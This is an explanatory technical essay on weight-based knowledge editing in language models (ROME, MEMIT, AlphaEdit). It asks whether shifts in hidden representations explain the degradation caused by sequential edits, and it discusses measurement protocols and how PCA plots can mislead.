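# Does hidden-representation shift explain the damage done by editing a language model's weights?

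## What weight editing changes, and what the shift explanation claims

Knowledge editing, or model editing, changes particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. An edit might make the model finish "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". Some methods use weight edits, which directly change some of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. These edits are meant to alter the chosen facts and leave everything else as it was. Editing is attractive because facts go out of date and retraining a large model to keep up with them is expensive.

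A single weight edit usually has small side effects. But after hundreds or thousands of edits to the same model, known as sequential editing, the model can lose abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Many papers attribute this damage to a shift in the model's hidden representations, the vectors it computes between input and output. They support this explanation with two-dimensional plots of those vectors before and after editing.

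### Layers and hidden representations

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in a model such as Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two contributions to each of them:

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here hˡ is the token's hidden representation, or activation, which is its vector after layer l. The term aˡ comes from attention, which brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The term mˡ comes from a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

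Each block adds its output to a running sum, often called the residual stream, so a change at layer 5 carries through all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The change also alters what those layers compute, because the running sum is their input.

### A weight matrix as a memory

A feed-forward block contains two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed treating the pair as a memory. In their account, each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second is a value that the block adds to its output when the pattern occurs. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed annotators the text fragments that activated each key most. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every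 key, such as fragments about television shows.

The editing literature mostly uses the same two words differently. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and they treated the second matrix alone as the memory. Call that matrix W. A key k is the vector that enters it, a value v is the vector that leaves it, and the memory is plain multiplication: v = Wk. (Attention has "keys" and "values" too, which are unrelated.)

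They chose this matrix after an experiment called causal tracing. They added noise to the words naming a fact's subject, so that the model lost the answer, and then restored one hidden vector at a time to see how much of the answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, and feed-forward blocks in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. Whether facts are stored in such a compact place is disputed. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) states the opposite view in its title. The editing formulas need only a matrix on the path from subject to answer whose output can be made to carry the new fact,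 even if the fact is not stored there.

### How ROME computes an edit

An edit takes two steps. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with the false statement "The capital of Malaysia is Singapore". The first step finds the value that would make the model produce "Singapore". The second changes W so that the key for Malaysia yields that value.

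In ROME, the key kₑ is the vector entering W at the last token of the subject, averaged over about 50 short random prefixes so that it does not depend on one context. To find the target value vₑ, ROME holds the weights fixed, substitutes a trial vector for the block's output at that token, and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model assigns high probability to the new answer. A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model continues "Malaysia is a", so that the model still describes Malaysia as a country.

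What remains is a problem in linear algebra with an exact solution:

W′ = W + (vₑ − Wkₑ)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The factor vₑ − Wkₑ is the residual, the gap between the edit's target value and the matrix's current output. The row vector (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ determines how much of that residual is added to the output for any other key. The matrix C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and it represents which directions ordinary keys occupy. Among all matrices that map kₑ exactly to vₑ, W′ changes the outputs for ordinary keys least, in the least-squares sense. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a single column times a single row.

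### A rank-one edit by hand

As a small example, let the memory W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged, and let C also be the identity. The edit should make W map the key (1, 0) to (1, 1).

The residual is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), and the divisor is 1. The weight change is the column (0, 1) times the row (1, 0), a matrix with a 1 in the lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding it to W gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now gives (1, 1), as intended. The key (0.6, 0.8), which the edit was not meant to affect, now gives (0.6, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1).

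Suppose a second edit repairs the side effect by mapping (0.6, 0.8) back to itself. The residual is now (0, −0.6), and the same formula gives the last column below.

| Key | Original value | After the first edit | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.64) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.52) |

In this small example of sequential editing, the repair works, but it undoes about a third of the first edit and disturbs the key that the first edit had not affected.

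Overlap between keys is how an edit reaches other inputs. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, give the general rule. An edit at kₑ moves the output for any other key k by

p × (vₑ − Wkₑ), where p = kₑᵀC⁻¹k / kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ

In the first edit above, p is 1 for the edited key, 0.6 for (0.6, 0.8) and 0 for (0, 1). The matrix C changes what counts as overlap. If the two coordinates of ordinary keys tend to rise together, for example when C has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, then p falls to 0.2 for (0.6, 0.8). But it becomes −0.5 for (0, 1), although that key is at right angles to the edited one. The formula reduces the edit's effect along the common direction but increases it along a rarer one.

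These side effects add up over many edits. Hu and colleagues computed p for pairs of facts in several model families, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1, and found some overlap in every layer they tested. Most values were very close to zero, with a long tail of larger ones, and bigger models had less overlap. They argue that the accumulated interference grows in proportion to the number of edits and eventually ruins the model. Since the overlaps centre on zero, some of the terms should cancel, so the rate of growth seems to need measuring in each model.

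The long tail contains pairs of related facts, as one would expect. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports that keys for different subjects in Qwen2.5-14B are nearly orthogonal, but keys for closely related subjects, such as successive iPhones, are highly correlated, and an edit to one affects the model's answers about another. Two facts about the same subject have the most similar keys, because the key encodes little besides the subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) measured key similarity near 1 for such pairs in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the first edit of a pair survived much less often than when the two edits concerned different subjects.

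### MEMIT: many edits at once

ROME writes one fact at a time into one layer. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built for thousands of facts, writes a whole batch into several layers. Stack the keys of the new facts as the columns of a matrix K₁, and their residuals as the columns of R. The change to one layer's matrix is then

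Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the same kind of key statistic as C, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how much the old associations count against the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective, preserve the old and memorise the new. ROME demands that the new fact fit exactly, while MEMIT accepts a least-squares compromise. On the toy memory, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move the key (1, 0) only halfway, to (1, 0.5), and the bystander (0.6, 0.8) would land on (0.6, 1.1).

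MEMIT also picks its target in a different place. At the last layer of the range it edits, it searches for a hidden representation that would make the model give the new answer. It then works upward through the range (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J), and each layer supplies an equal share of the remaining distance. After changing one layer, MEMIT has to run the model again because the keys entering the next layer have changed. The overlap rule therefore covers only part of the effect of editing several layers, because the vectors entering the later matrices change along with the matrices themselves.

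### From a wrong neighbour to collapse

The mildest damage is a changed answer about a subject similar to the edited one. Meng and colleagues tested for this in the original ROME paper with neighbourhood prompts, which are questions about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. After a single edit in GPT-2 XL, the share of these prompts on which the model still gave the true answer the higher probability fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. The MEMIT paper reported far worse damage in October 2022. After 10,000 ROME edits applied one after another to GPT-J, accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

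Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tracked a model's decline under ROME. At first the model slowly lost earlier edits and some skill on ordinary language tasks. Then, after between about 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the sample, a single edit left it unable to recall earlier edits, take new ones or do any of the test tasks. Damage this severe is called collapse, and a collapsed model often generates one word over and over.

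The sudden collapses were partly caused by a programming error. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) showed that the published ROME code used the prefix-averaged key in some places of the update formula and the key of the bare prompt in others. With mismatched keys, the divisor can be close to zero, which makes the weight change enormous. Using one key throughout removed the sudden collapses over 5,000 sequential edits, but the gradual decline remained. Later editing methods have delayed that decline until several thousand edits, and in some tests beyond 10,000, though *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) still calls reliable behaviour under repeated edits a central challenge.

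### Three claims inside one explanation

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known statement of the shift explanation. According to the paper, existing editors overfit to the new facts, which shifts the distribution of hidden representations, and as edits accumulate the model forgets and finally collapses. The paper's own editor modifies MEMIT by confining each weight change to directions that the keys of preserved facts barely use. The evidence for the shift is a pair of plots in which the edited Llama-3's representations move away from the original model's under older editors but stay in place under AlphaEdit.

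Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also make this argument in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*. They plotted activations for 1,000 held-out prompts (unrelated to any edit) after 100 and 500 edits. The points drifted and spread, and they suggest that later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training, which could trigger broad failures. *MetaKE* (2026) compares its own editor with AlphaEdit on a similar plot and takes the smaller visible movement as a sign that the model's internal geometry has been preserved.

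Arguments of this kind run together three claims:

- (a) The damage passes through the hidden representations.
- (b) The size of the shift predicts the damage.
- (c) A two-dimensional plot shows the shift that matters.

For a fixed input, (a) is true by construction. Suppose an editor has changed matrices in layers 3 to 8. We run the original model on a prompt and record every token's vector as it leaves layer 8. We then run the edited model on the same prompt and replace every token's vector there with the recorded one. From layer 9 onward, the two models have identical weights and inputs. Attention in those layers uses only the vectors that enter them, so the edited layers have no other way to affect the result. The later layers therefore produce exactly what they did in the original model, including the final output.

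The argument holds regardless of what the edit was or whether it did any harm. The restoration would succeed even if the edited matrices were filled with random numbers. It would also succeed after a perfect edit, erasing the new fact along with everything else the edit changed.

Researchers who patch activations, copying them from one run of a model into another, know this problem well. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a closely related result by the same layer-by-layer reasoning and notes that the result holds for a randomly initialised transformer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches the residual stream at only one token, on the grounds that patching every token is uninformative. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the general point that a component copied from a clean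 run already reflects clean versions of everything before it, so restoring it can bring the behaviour back without showing which earlier part mattered.

So (a) cannot support the shift explanation over its rivals. Even if the cause is overlapping keys, overfitted target values, or weights that have grown too large, the harm can only reach the output through the hidden representations.

It doesn't support (b) either. In the toy memory, the first edit moved the output for (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.4), a shift of length 0.6. If the rest of the network answers "yes" when the second number exceeds 1, this shift flips the answer, but if the network uses only the first number, the same shift leaves the answer unchanged. Restoring the original vector gives the original answer in both cases, so a successful restoration doesn't show whether a shift of a given size was ruinous or harmless. How much a shift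 hurts depends on how the later layers use the direction it takes. In real models, bigger shifts may still go with more damage, since a large enough shift is likely to affect something the later layers use. This would need to be checked across edited models, because some might shift a long way and keep their abilities while others shift slightly and lose them.

(c) is even further from (a). The restoration argument concerns every coordinate of every token's vector, while a plot keeps only two numbers per point out of thousands. In the toy example, a plot of only the first coordinate would show no movement in the key (0.6, 0.8), even when its answer has flipped. A plot can also show a large shift that does little damage, if the later layers largely ignore the directions that dominate the plot. Both (b) and (c) are open empirical questions, and they need separate evidence because shift measured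 in the full space might predict damage well even if it is invisible or misleading in published plots.

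## Recording activations and behaviour from the same models

To find out whether larger shifts go with more damage, a study must record both each edited model's activations on a fixed set of prompts and its performance on tasks the edits should not have affected. Papers often take these measurements from different models. For example, Yang and colleagues plot activations for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after edits from one dataset, but give benchmark scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after edits from another. Both results may be sound, but together they can't show whether models with larger shifts also had more damage.

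### Prompts

An edit is supposed to change the activations on its own prompt, so a shift there is not a sign of damage. Recordings on edited prompts can instead show how the model holds the new fact. In *STEAM*, Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 edits from CounterFact, a standard collection of deliberately false facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in London". They recorded the final token's activation at every layer and compared it with recordings for true facts that share the new answer, such as "The River Thames flows through London". The edited facts followed a separate path through the layers, and the probability of the new answer jumped in the middle layers instead of rising gradually. This suggests that editing stores a fact in an unusual way, but these recordings don't show what happens to the model's other knowledge.

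Researchers have to look for damage on prompts other than the edited ones. Neighbourhood prompts are the most sensitive choice, because their keys overlap most with those of the edited prompts. Yang and colleagues used them to test FisherEdit, their own editor, which penalises changes to the weights that most affect the model's predictions. They plotted each edit as a point, with the distance that the edited prompt's activation moved on the horizontal axis and the average distance for ten neighbourhood prompts on the vertical axis. This helps to distinguish a precise editor from one that hardly changes anything, since the latter would have small values on both axes.

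FisherEdit moved activations clearly less than AlphaEdit did at layer 4, the first edited layer, but the difference was smaller at layer 8, the last edited layer. On the same model and dataset, their behaviour differed by less than one percentage point, with the true answer staying more probable than the new one on 71.08% of neighbourhood prompts under FisherEdit and 70.14% under AlphaEdit.

Detecting broad losses requires held-out facts about unrelated subjects, and general text, because neighbourhood prompts are too similar to the edits in wording and subject. The general text should come from a source that the editor did not use in its calculations. MEMIT and AlphaEdit use Wikipedia text to estimate which keys to protect, and WikiText, a common test of general language ability, is also made up of Wikipedia articles. A small shift on WikiText may therefore mean only that the editor protected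 that kind of text. FisherEdit has the same problem with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, because it uses 1,000 MMLU examples to determine which weights matter.

The right baseline for a fact edited earlier in the sequence is the checkpoint saved just after that edit. By the thousandth edit, for example, the model may have lost the tenth, but a comparison with the unedited model would mix that loss with the change the tenth edit was meant to make.

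*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) shows how much the baseline can matter in a related setting. A 48-layer model learned seven tasks in a row, storing what it learned in a lookup table in one version and in small add-on matrices (LoRA) in another. Compared with the original model, activations on general maths text changed by 26% in the table version and 97% in the LoRA version, but the two versions forgot earlier tasks about equally. Forgetting tracked how far activations on each task's own inputs had moved from the checkpoint at which the model had just learned that task.

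### Layers: new weights and new keys

When an editor changes several layers, as MEMIT does, the later matrices receive new keys as well as new weights. Write k and W for the original key and matrix, and k′ and W′ for those in the edited model. The output changes by W′k′ − Wk. Adding and subtracting W′k gives

v′ − v = (W′ − W)k + W′(k′ − k)

Wu splits the change in output, W′k′ − Wk, exactly into two terms. The first, (W′ − W)k, is the effect of the new weights on the old key. The second, W′(k′ − k), is key drift, the change in the incoming key multiplied by the new weights.

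In the toy memory from the previous section, the first edit had no effect on the key (0, 1). Suppose an edit in an earlier layer changes that key to (0.2, 1). The weight term is still zero, but the edited matrix maps the new key to (0.2, 1.2). The output has moved by (0.2, 0.2), entirely because of key drift.

AlphaEdit protects only the weight term and does nothing about keys that have already changed. This protection also seems weaker than the theory suggests. Yang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's default settings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct rule out only a few dozen of more than 14,000 directions. Switching this restriction off barely affected the editing scores, while changing the penalty on the size of each update affected them a great deal.

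The split depends on which term is added and subtracted. Using Wk′ instead gives (W′ − W)k′ + W(k′ − k), which in the example assigns (0, 0.2) to the weights and (0.2, 0) to the drift. Studies should state which version they use. For a single matrix, the saved keys and the two sets of weights are enough to compute both terms. A whole layer is not linear, so separating the two effects takes an extra run in which the edited layer receives the original inputs, or the original layer receives the edited ones. Wu had no such run and could report only the total for each block.

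When an editor changes layers 4 to 8, any shift in layer 4's output comes from its new weights, because its inputs are the same as before. From layer 9 onward the weights are the original ones, so the whole shift comes from earlier layers. The shift is harder to interpret in layers 5 to 8, where new weights act on changed inputs. Yang and colleagues give this as the reason their comparison at layer 8 is noisier.

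An experiment on merging edits suggests how strongly changes in lower layers can affect higher ones. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) simulated ten institutions that each computed 500 edits to GPT-2 XL separately, then combined their weight changes. They proved that the combined change equals the change from editing all 5,000 facts in one place, provided that every institution computes keys from the same model state. Editing five layers breaks this condition, because each institution's changes to the lower layers alter the keys it computes for the higher ones.

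With five edited layers, the combined weight change differed from the central one by an average of 0.4547 times the size of the central change, and the difference grew from layer 13 to layer 17. With only layer 17 edited, the difference fell to 0.0176, and the gap in edit success shrank from 2.41 percentage points to no more than 0.10. These numbers compare weight changes, not activations, so they don't measure key drift directly, but they show that edits in lower layers can lead an editor to compute a substantially different update in higher layers.

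The vector that enters the model's output layer is also worth recording, because comparing it before and after an edit shows how far the activation moved and whether it moved in a direction that changes the answer. Edits to feed-forward weights don't change the output layer, so a candidate token's score changes by exactly u · (h′ − h), where u is that token's row in the output matrix and h and h′ are the vectors entering the layer before and after editing. The right answer's lead over a rival therefore changes by (u_right − u_rival) · (h′ − h), and the rival overtakes it if the lead shrinks by more than its original size.

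### Token positions

ROME and MEMIT write a fact at the subject's last token, but the model predicts the answer from the prompt's final token. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the first is the end of "Needle" and the second is "of". The change at "Needle" has not reached "of" at the output of the first edited layer, because only attention in later layers can carry it there.

This affects how to read the FisherEdit plot, because Yang and colleagues recorded activations at the final token. Unless the subject ends the prompt, their layer-4 measurements exclude the intended change at the subject. They reflect how much the new weights disturb the final token, which is a side effect even on the edited prompt. By layer 8, the measurements also include any information attention has moved there from the subject.

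Recording both positions avoids the ambiguity. In general text, the model makes a prediction at every token, so it makes sense to record all positions, or the same random sample of positions for every model.

### Checkpoints and noise

Activations and behaviour should be measured at the same saved checkpoints, spaced closely enough to show the decline. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. They applied ROME to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. At layer 30, they measured how well the ten main directions of variation in the activations still aligned with the original ones, from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (full alignment).

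| ROME edits | Alignment at layer 30 | Edited facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.971 | 73% |
| 20 | 0.274 | 43% |
| 50 | 0.029 | 2% |

Nearly all of the change happens between 10 and 50 edits, so checkpoints at only 1 and 100 edits could not have shown whether the two declines happened together. However, the two measurements are matched by edit count and not always by model, because the success rates for the shortest runs are averages over many separately edited copies.

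Some of the recorded difference may have nothing to do with editing. After a single edit to Llama-2-13B, Ren and colleagues report an average activation change at layer 30 of 9.36 for AlphaEdit, 9.36 for MEMIT and 9.37 for ROME. At layer 35, the figures are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12. Three different weight changes seem unlikely to produce nearly identical activation changes at one layer and almost none five layers later. A mismatch between the recordings made before and after editing, for example in numerical precision or token position, seems a more likely cause.

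Sugawara and Okada traced the remaining gap of 0.0176 in their single-layer test to how they had batched the prompts. In the 16-bit number format they used, a prompt's activations depend slightly on which other prompts share its batch. In a separate test at 32-bit precision, changing the batch size also affected behaviour, flipping 3 of 694 right-or-wrong outcomes. Recording the unedited model twice, with the prompts batched differently, gives a noise floor for every later comparison.

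Results also vary with the order of the edits. In the main test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FisherEdit preserved 2.43 percentage points more neighbourhood answers than AlphaEdit. Averaged over three shuffled orders, the advantage was 0.16 points.

### Measures of behaviour

The usual editing scores compare the probabilities of two answers. For a prompt q and an answer a with T tokens, let

ℓ(a | q) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

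This is the answer's average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means a more probable answer. Yang and colleagues define three scores with it:

- Efficacy is the share of edited prompts on which the new answer has a lower ℓ than the old one.
- Generalisation is the same share for paraphrases of those prompts.
- Specificity is the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the true answer still has a lower ℓ than the edit's new answer.

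Only specificity measures damage to facts outside the edits. But each of the three scores compares only two answers, so a model that produces noise will score about 50%. Yang and colleagues report that after about 1,000 MEMIT edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 52.52% on specificity, 48.00% on efficacy and 47.64% on generalisation. The model was therefore probably close to guessing throughout, rather than retaining half of the neighbouring facts. When Ren and colleagues had the similar Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write out its answers after 1,000 MEMIT edits, all of its scores were zero.

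Perplexity and benchmark accuracy measure broader damage. Perplexity is the exponential of ℓ computed over ordinary text. A value of 11 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Under FisherEdit, the perplexity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WikiText rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. Benchmark accuracy is the share of correct answers on a fixed test, such as MMLU. It can show which abilities have suffered, but only if the unedited model was good at the test.

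In free generation, the model writes its own answer one token at a time, and a person or another model marks it. Many editing studies instead use teacher forcing, where they supply the earlier tokens of the correct answer and check whether the model predicts the next one. If the answer is "New York City", the model can get credit for predicting "York" after "New", even if it would never have started with "New".

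### AlphaEdit at up to 10,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, applied several of these measures to one editor, AlphaEdit. Using its official code, they largely reproduced the published efficacy, generalisation and specificity after 2,000 edits. On Llama3-8B, for example, efficacy was 99.25%, against a published 98.90%. They then continued to 10,000 edits on four models, running benchmarks after every 1,000.

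Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, where the original evaluation had stopped, and declined from about 5,000. AlphaEdit's t-SNE figure, in which the activations stay in place, therefore can't show what happens to them once performance falls. Llama3-8B had the largest loss on MMLU. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from roughly 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. If that score is an average over the four answer letters, a model that always chose the same letter would get 0.1. The fall may therefore mean that the model no longer responds to the question, not only that it has forgotten the facts.

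The same model's F1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, dropped from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Llama3.2-3B collapsed on BoolQ before reaching 5,000 edits, within the first few thousand. GPT-J and GPT2-XL avoided collapse on the benchmarks, but they had started low on several of them, so their scores had less room to fall.

Refusals also changed, as measured by XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama3-8B's score held until about 5,000 edits, then fell sharply to the level of the other three models. A single score covers both kinds of request, so it is unclear whether the model started to comply with unsafe requests or to refuse harmless ones.

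The CounterFact results are harder to interpret. At 5,000 edits, efficacy, generalisation and specificity were all between 46.7% and 51.4% on all four models, which is about chance. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J's efficacy had returned to 97.83%. Because the edits accumulate, a real recovery would mean that another 5,000 edits had repaired a collapsed model, yet GPT-J's benchmark scores never collapsed. A fault in the 5,000-edit evaluation seems more likely, though Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open. Llama3-8B's decline on the benchmarks is better evidence because it develops over several checkpoints.

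After 2,000 edits, the models generated incoherent text even though their probability-based scores matched the published ones. The official code for generating text appears to mishandle batches of prompts with different lengths. Replacing it seemed to fix the unedited models' output, but the edited models' text was still incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or another bug was responsible.

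They also tried AlphaEdit on newer models, making 2,000 edits to each. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with an efficacy of 99.80%, and on two Llama 3.2 models. It failed on Phi-3 (48.85%) and Gemma-2 (45.25%). They suggest that Phi-3's merged weight matrices interfere with the editing method, and that Gemma-2 rescales each feed-forward block's output in a way that the editing formula doesn't account for.

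The Phi-3 result may be weak evidence about editing, because the unedited model already scored 46.35%, while the other unedited models in the study scored between 8% and 22%. The evaluation was probably not working on that model. Differences in architecture may not fully explain the Gemma-2 result. Ren and colleagues got sequential-editing scores near zero with AlphaEdit on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose feed-forward blocks have the same layout as Llama 3's. They tried only two settings of one parameter, so poor tuning is another possible explanation.

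### How free generation changes the verdict

Ren and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with free generation. They limited answers to 50 tokens and used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge whether each matched the reference answer. Its verdicts matched those of human markers in 96% of 250 sampled cases. After the researchers made all the ZsRE edits in sequence, the model gave the new answer to 69.49% of edited questions, but its locality score, which covers questions unrelated to the edits, was 8.38%.

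The model scored 8.38% on locality after editing, compared with 14.26% before. On this measure, it lost about two-fifths of its correct answers, which is serious but far from total. Ren and colleagues define locality as the share of answers that editing leaves unchanged, so an unedited model should score 100%. But the judge marks answers against the reference, so the score also counts questions that the model could not answer even before editing.

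They also compared the edited model's output with its earlier output, token by token. After sequential editing, only 10.66% of tokens matched, and 1.31% of answers were identical. This comparison counts harmless rewording as change, so it probably overstates the damage.

The table collects results for AlphaEdit on material outside the edited facts.

| Source | Measure | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
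| Suresh and Hariharan | ZsRE specificity, 2,000 edits | Llama3-8B | 31.89 | 32.93 |
| Suresh and Hariharan | CounterFact specificity, 2,000 edits | Llama3-8B | 89.48 | 68.96 |
| Ren and colleagues | ZsRE locality, free generation, full dataset | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.26 | 8.38 |
| Ren and colleagues | WikiData locality, free generation, full dataset | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.19 | 1.33 |
| Ren and colleagues | Five maths benchmarks, 100 edits | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.47 | 53.12 |

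AlphaEdit's effects in the table range from no measurable harm to the loss of almost all the unrelated knowledge tested. The rows differ in model, edit count and measure, so the table can't show how much of the disagreement comes from each. But the measure clearly matters even within a single model. On the DeepSeek model, locality on ZsRE fell from 15.5% to 8.0% under sequential editing, while maths accuracy hardly changed. Researchers who paired activations with maths scores alone would have concluded that any shift they found was harmless.

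### A minimal recording protocol

1. Choose the prompts before editing: the edited facts and their paraphrases, about ten neighbourhood prompts per edit, 1,000 held-out facts that the unedited model answers correctly, and general text from a source that the editor does not use.
2. Save the unedited model and a series of checkpoints, for example at 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 edits. Add more wherever behaviour changes quickly. Repeat the run with at least three edit orders.
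3. At every checkpoint, record activations at the output of the first and last edited layers and at the input to the output layer. Use the subject's last token and the prompt's final token. For Llama-3-8B, 1,000 prompts at ten checkpoints take up about one gigabyte in 32-bit numbers. To separate weight effects from key drift, save the keys entering each edited matrix too.
4. Keep the tokenisation, numerical precision and batches identical across checkpoints. Record the unedited model a second time with different batches to get the noise floor.
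5. Measure behaviour on the same checkpoints and, where possible, the same prompts. Include specificity, perplexity, several benchmarks on which the unedited model does well, and free generation. Report the unedited model's score beside every result, and keep the generated text so that others can mark it again.

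## Projecting the activations into two dimensions

For each prompt, layer and token position, the recordings contain a vector h from the unedited model and a vector h′ from the edited one. In Llama-3-8B each vector has 4,096 numbers, but a two-dimensional plot can show only two. Projection methods differ in what information they keep, so the same recordings can appear as two distant clouds in one plot and show no visible change in another.

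In a small made-up dataset, the unedited activations have three uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01. The edit adds 5 to every point's third coordinate and changes nothing else. That coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.1 before the edit, so every point moves by 50 standard deviations along it.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points vary most. It first subtracts the mean μ from every point and computes the covariance matrix

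S = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ

For any direction u of length 1, the variance of the points along u is uᵀSu. The first component, u₁, is the direction with the largest variance, and the second, u₂, has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to u₁. u₁ and u₂ are the eigenvectors of S with the two largest eigenvalues, which equal the variances along them. Each activation h appears in the plot at (u₁ · (h − μ), u₂ · (h − μ)).

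PCA is linear, so if an edit moves an activation by δ, its dot moves by (u₁ · δ, u₂ · δ), which is never longer than δ. The activation has therefore moved at least as far as its dot. But an activation can also move without moving its dot, if δ is at right angles to both axes. PCA keeps the two directions with the most variance and discards the other 4,094. Activations could vary very little along a direction that determines whether the model answers "Paris" or "Seattle".

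Papers sometimes report how much of the variance the two components keep. In the made-up dataset, PCA fitted on the unedited activations keeps the first two coordinates and 99.99% of the variance, but the projection doesn't show the edit at all.

### Which activations to fit on

The most important choice when comparing activations from before and after an edit is which activations determine the axes. These can be the unedited activations alone, both sets pooled, or each set separately.

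Fitting the axes on the unedited activations makes the plot show how far the edit moved points along the original model's main directions of variation. The axes also stay the same when the study adds more edited models. But the plot doesn't show any change along directions in which the original activations hardly varied.

Pooling lets the edit influence the axes. For two sets of equal size, with covariances S and S′ and means that differ by δ, the pooled covariance is

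½(S + S′) + ¼δδᵀ

In the made-up dataset, the last term adds 25/4 = 6.25 to the third variance, raising it to 6.26. The third coordinate now has the second-largest variance, and the plot shows two separate clouds.

Separate fits give each set its own mean and axes. Subtracting each mean removes the whole shift, so the two plots in the example would look the same. Separate fits can also show differences that don't exist. If u is an eigenvector, so is −u, and a program may return either, which can make one plot a mirror image of the other. A small change in the variances can also change which direction the second axis represents. Because the two plots don't share axes, overlaying them doesn't show movement.

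| PCA fitted on | Variances along the two plotted axes | Distance between the plotted centres |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited activations | 100 and 1 | 0 |
| Both sets pooled | 100 and 6.26 | 5 |
| Each set separately | 100 and 1 in both plots | 0 |

Even with pooling, a shift may not appear in the plot. The third coordinate appears only if its pooled variance exceeds 1, which requires a shift of more than about 1.99. A shift of 1.9 would leave the plot unchanged, even though it is 19 times the original spread along that axis and completely separates the two sets.

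Plotting several editors together creates a further problem, because the editor that moves the activations most can determine the direction of an axis. Suppose the activations have a fourth coordinate, also with variance 0.01, and a second editor moves every point by 50 along it. PCA on all three sets aligns one axis with the first coordinate and the other almost exactly with the fourth. The first editor's shift of 5 then appears as a movement of about 0.25 on an axis that extends to 50. The first editor would seem to have left the activations unchanged, mainly because the second editor's shift is so much larger.

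### A PCA plot of drift under MEMIT

Liu and colleagues plotted activations on 1,000 held-out prompts for the unedited model, one edited with MEMIT, and one edited with MEMIT plus Norm-Anchor Scaling, their own addition, which rescales each new value vector to a fixed length. They fitted PCA on the unedited activations and plotted all three models in the same two dimensions after 100 and 500 edits, with a cross at each cloud's mean and an ellipse around its 95% region. They also measured the distance from the unedited mean to each edited mean in the original space, before projection.

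The drift under MEMIT was far larger after 500 edits than after 100. Because the axes came from the unedited model, the drift is real movement along directions in which the original activations already varied a lot.

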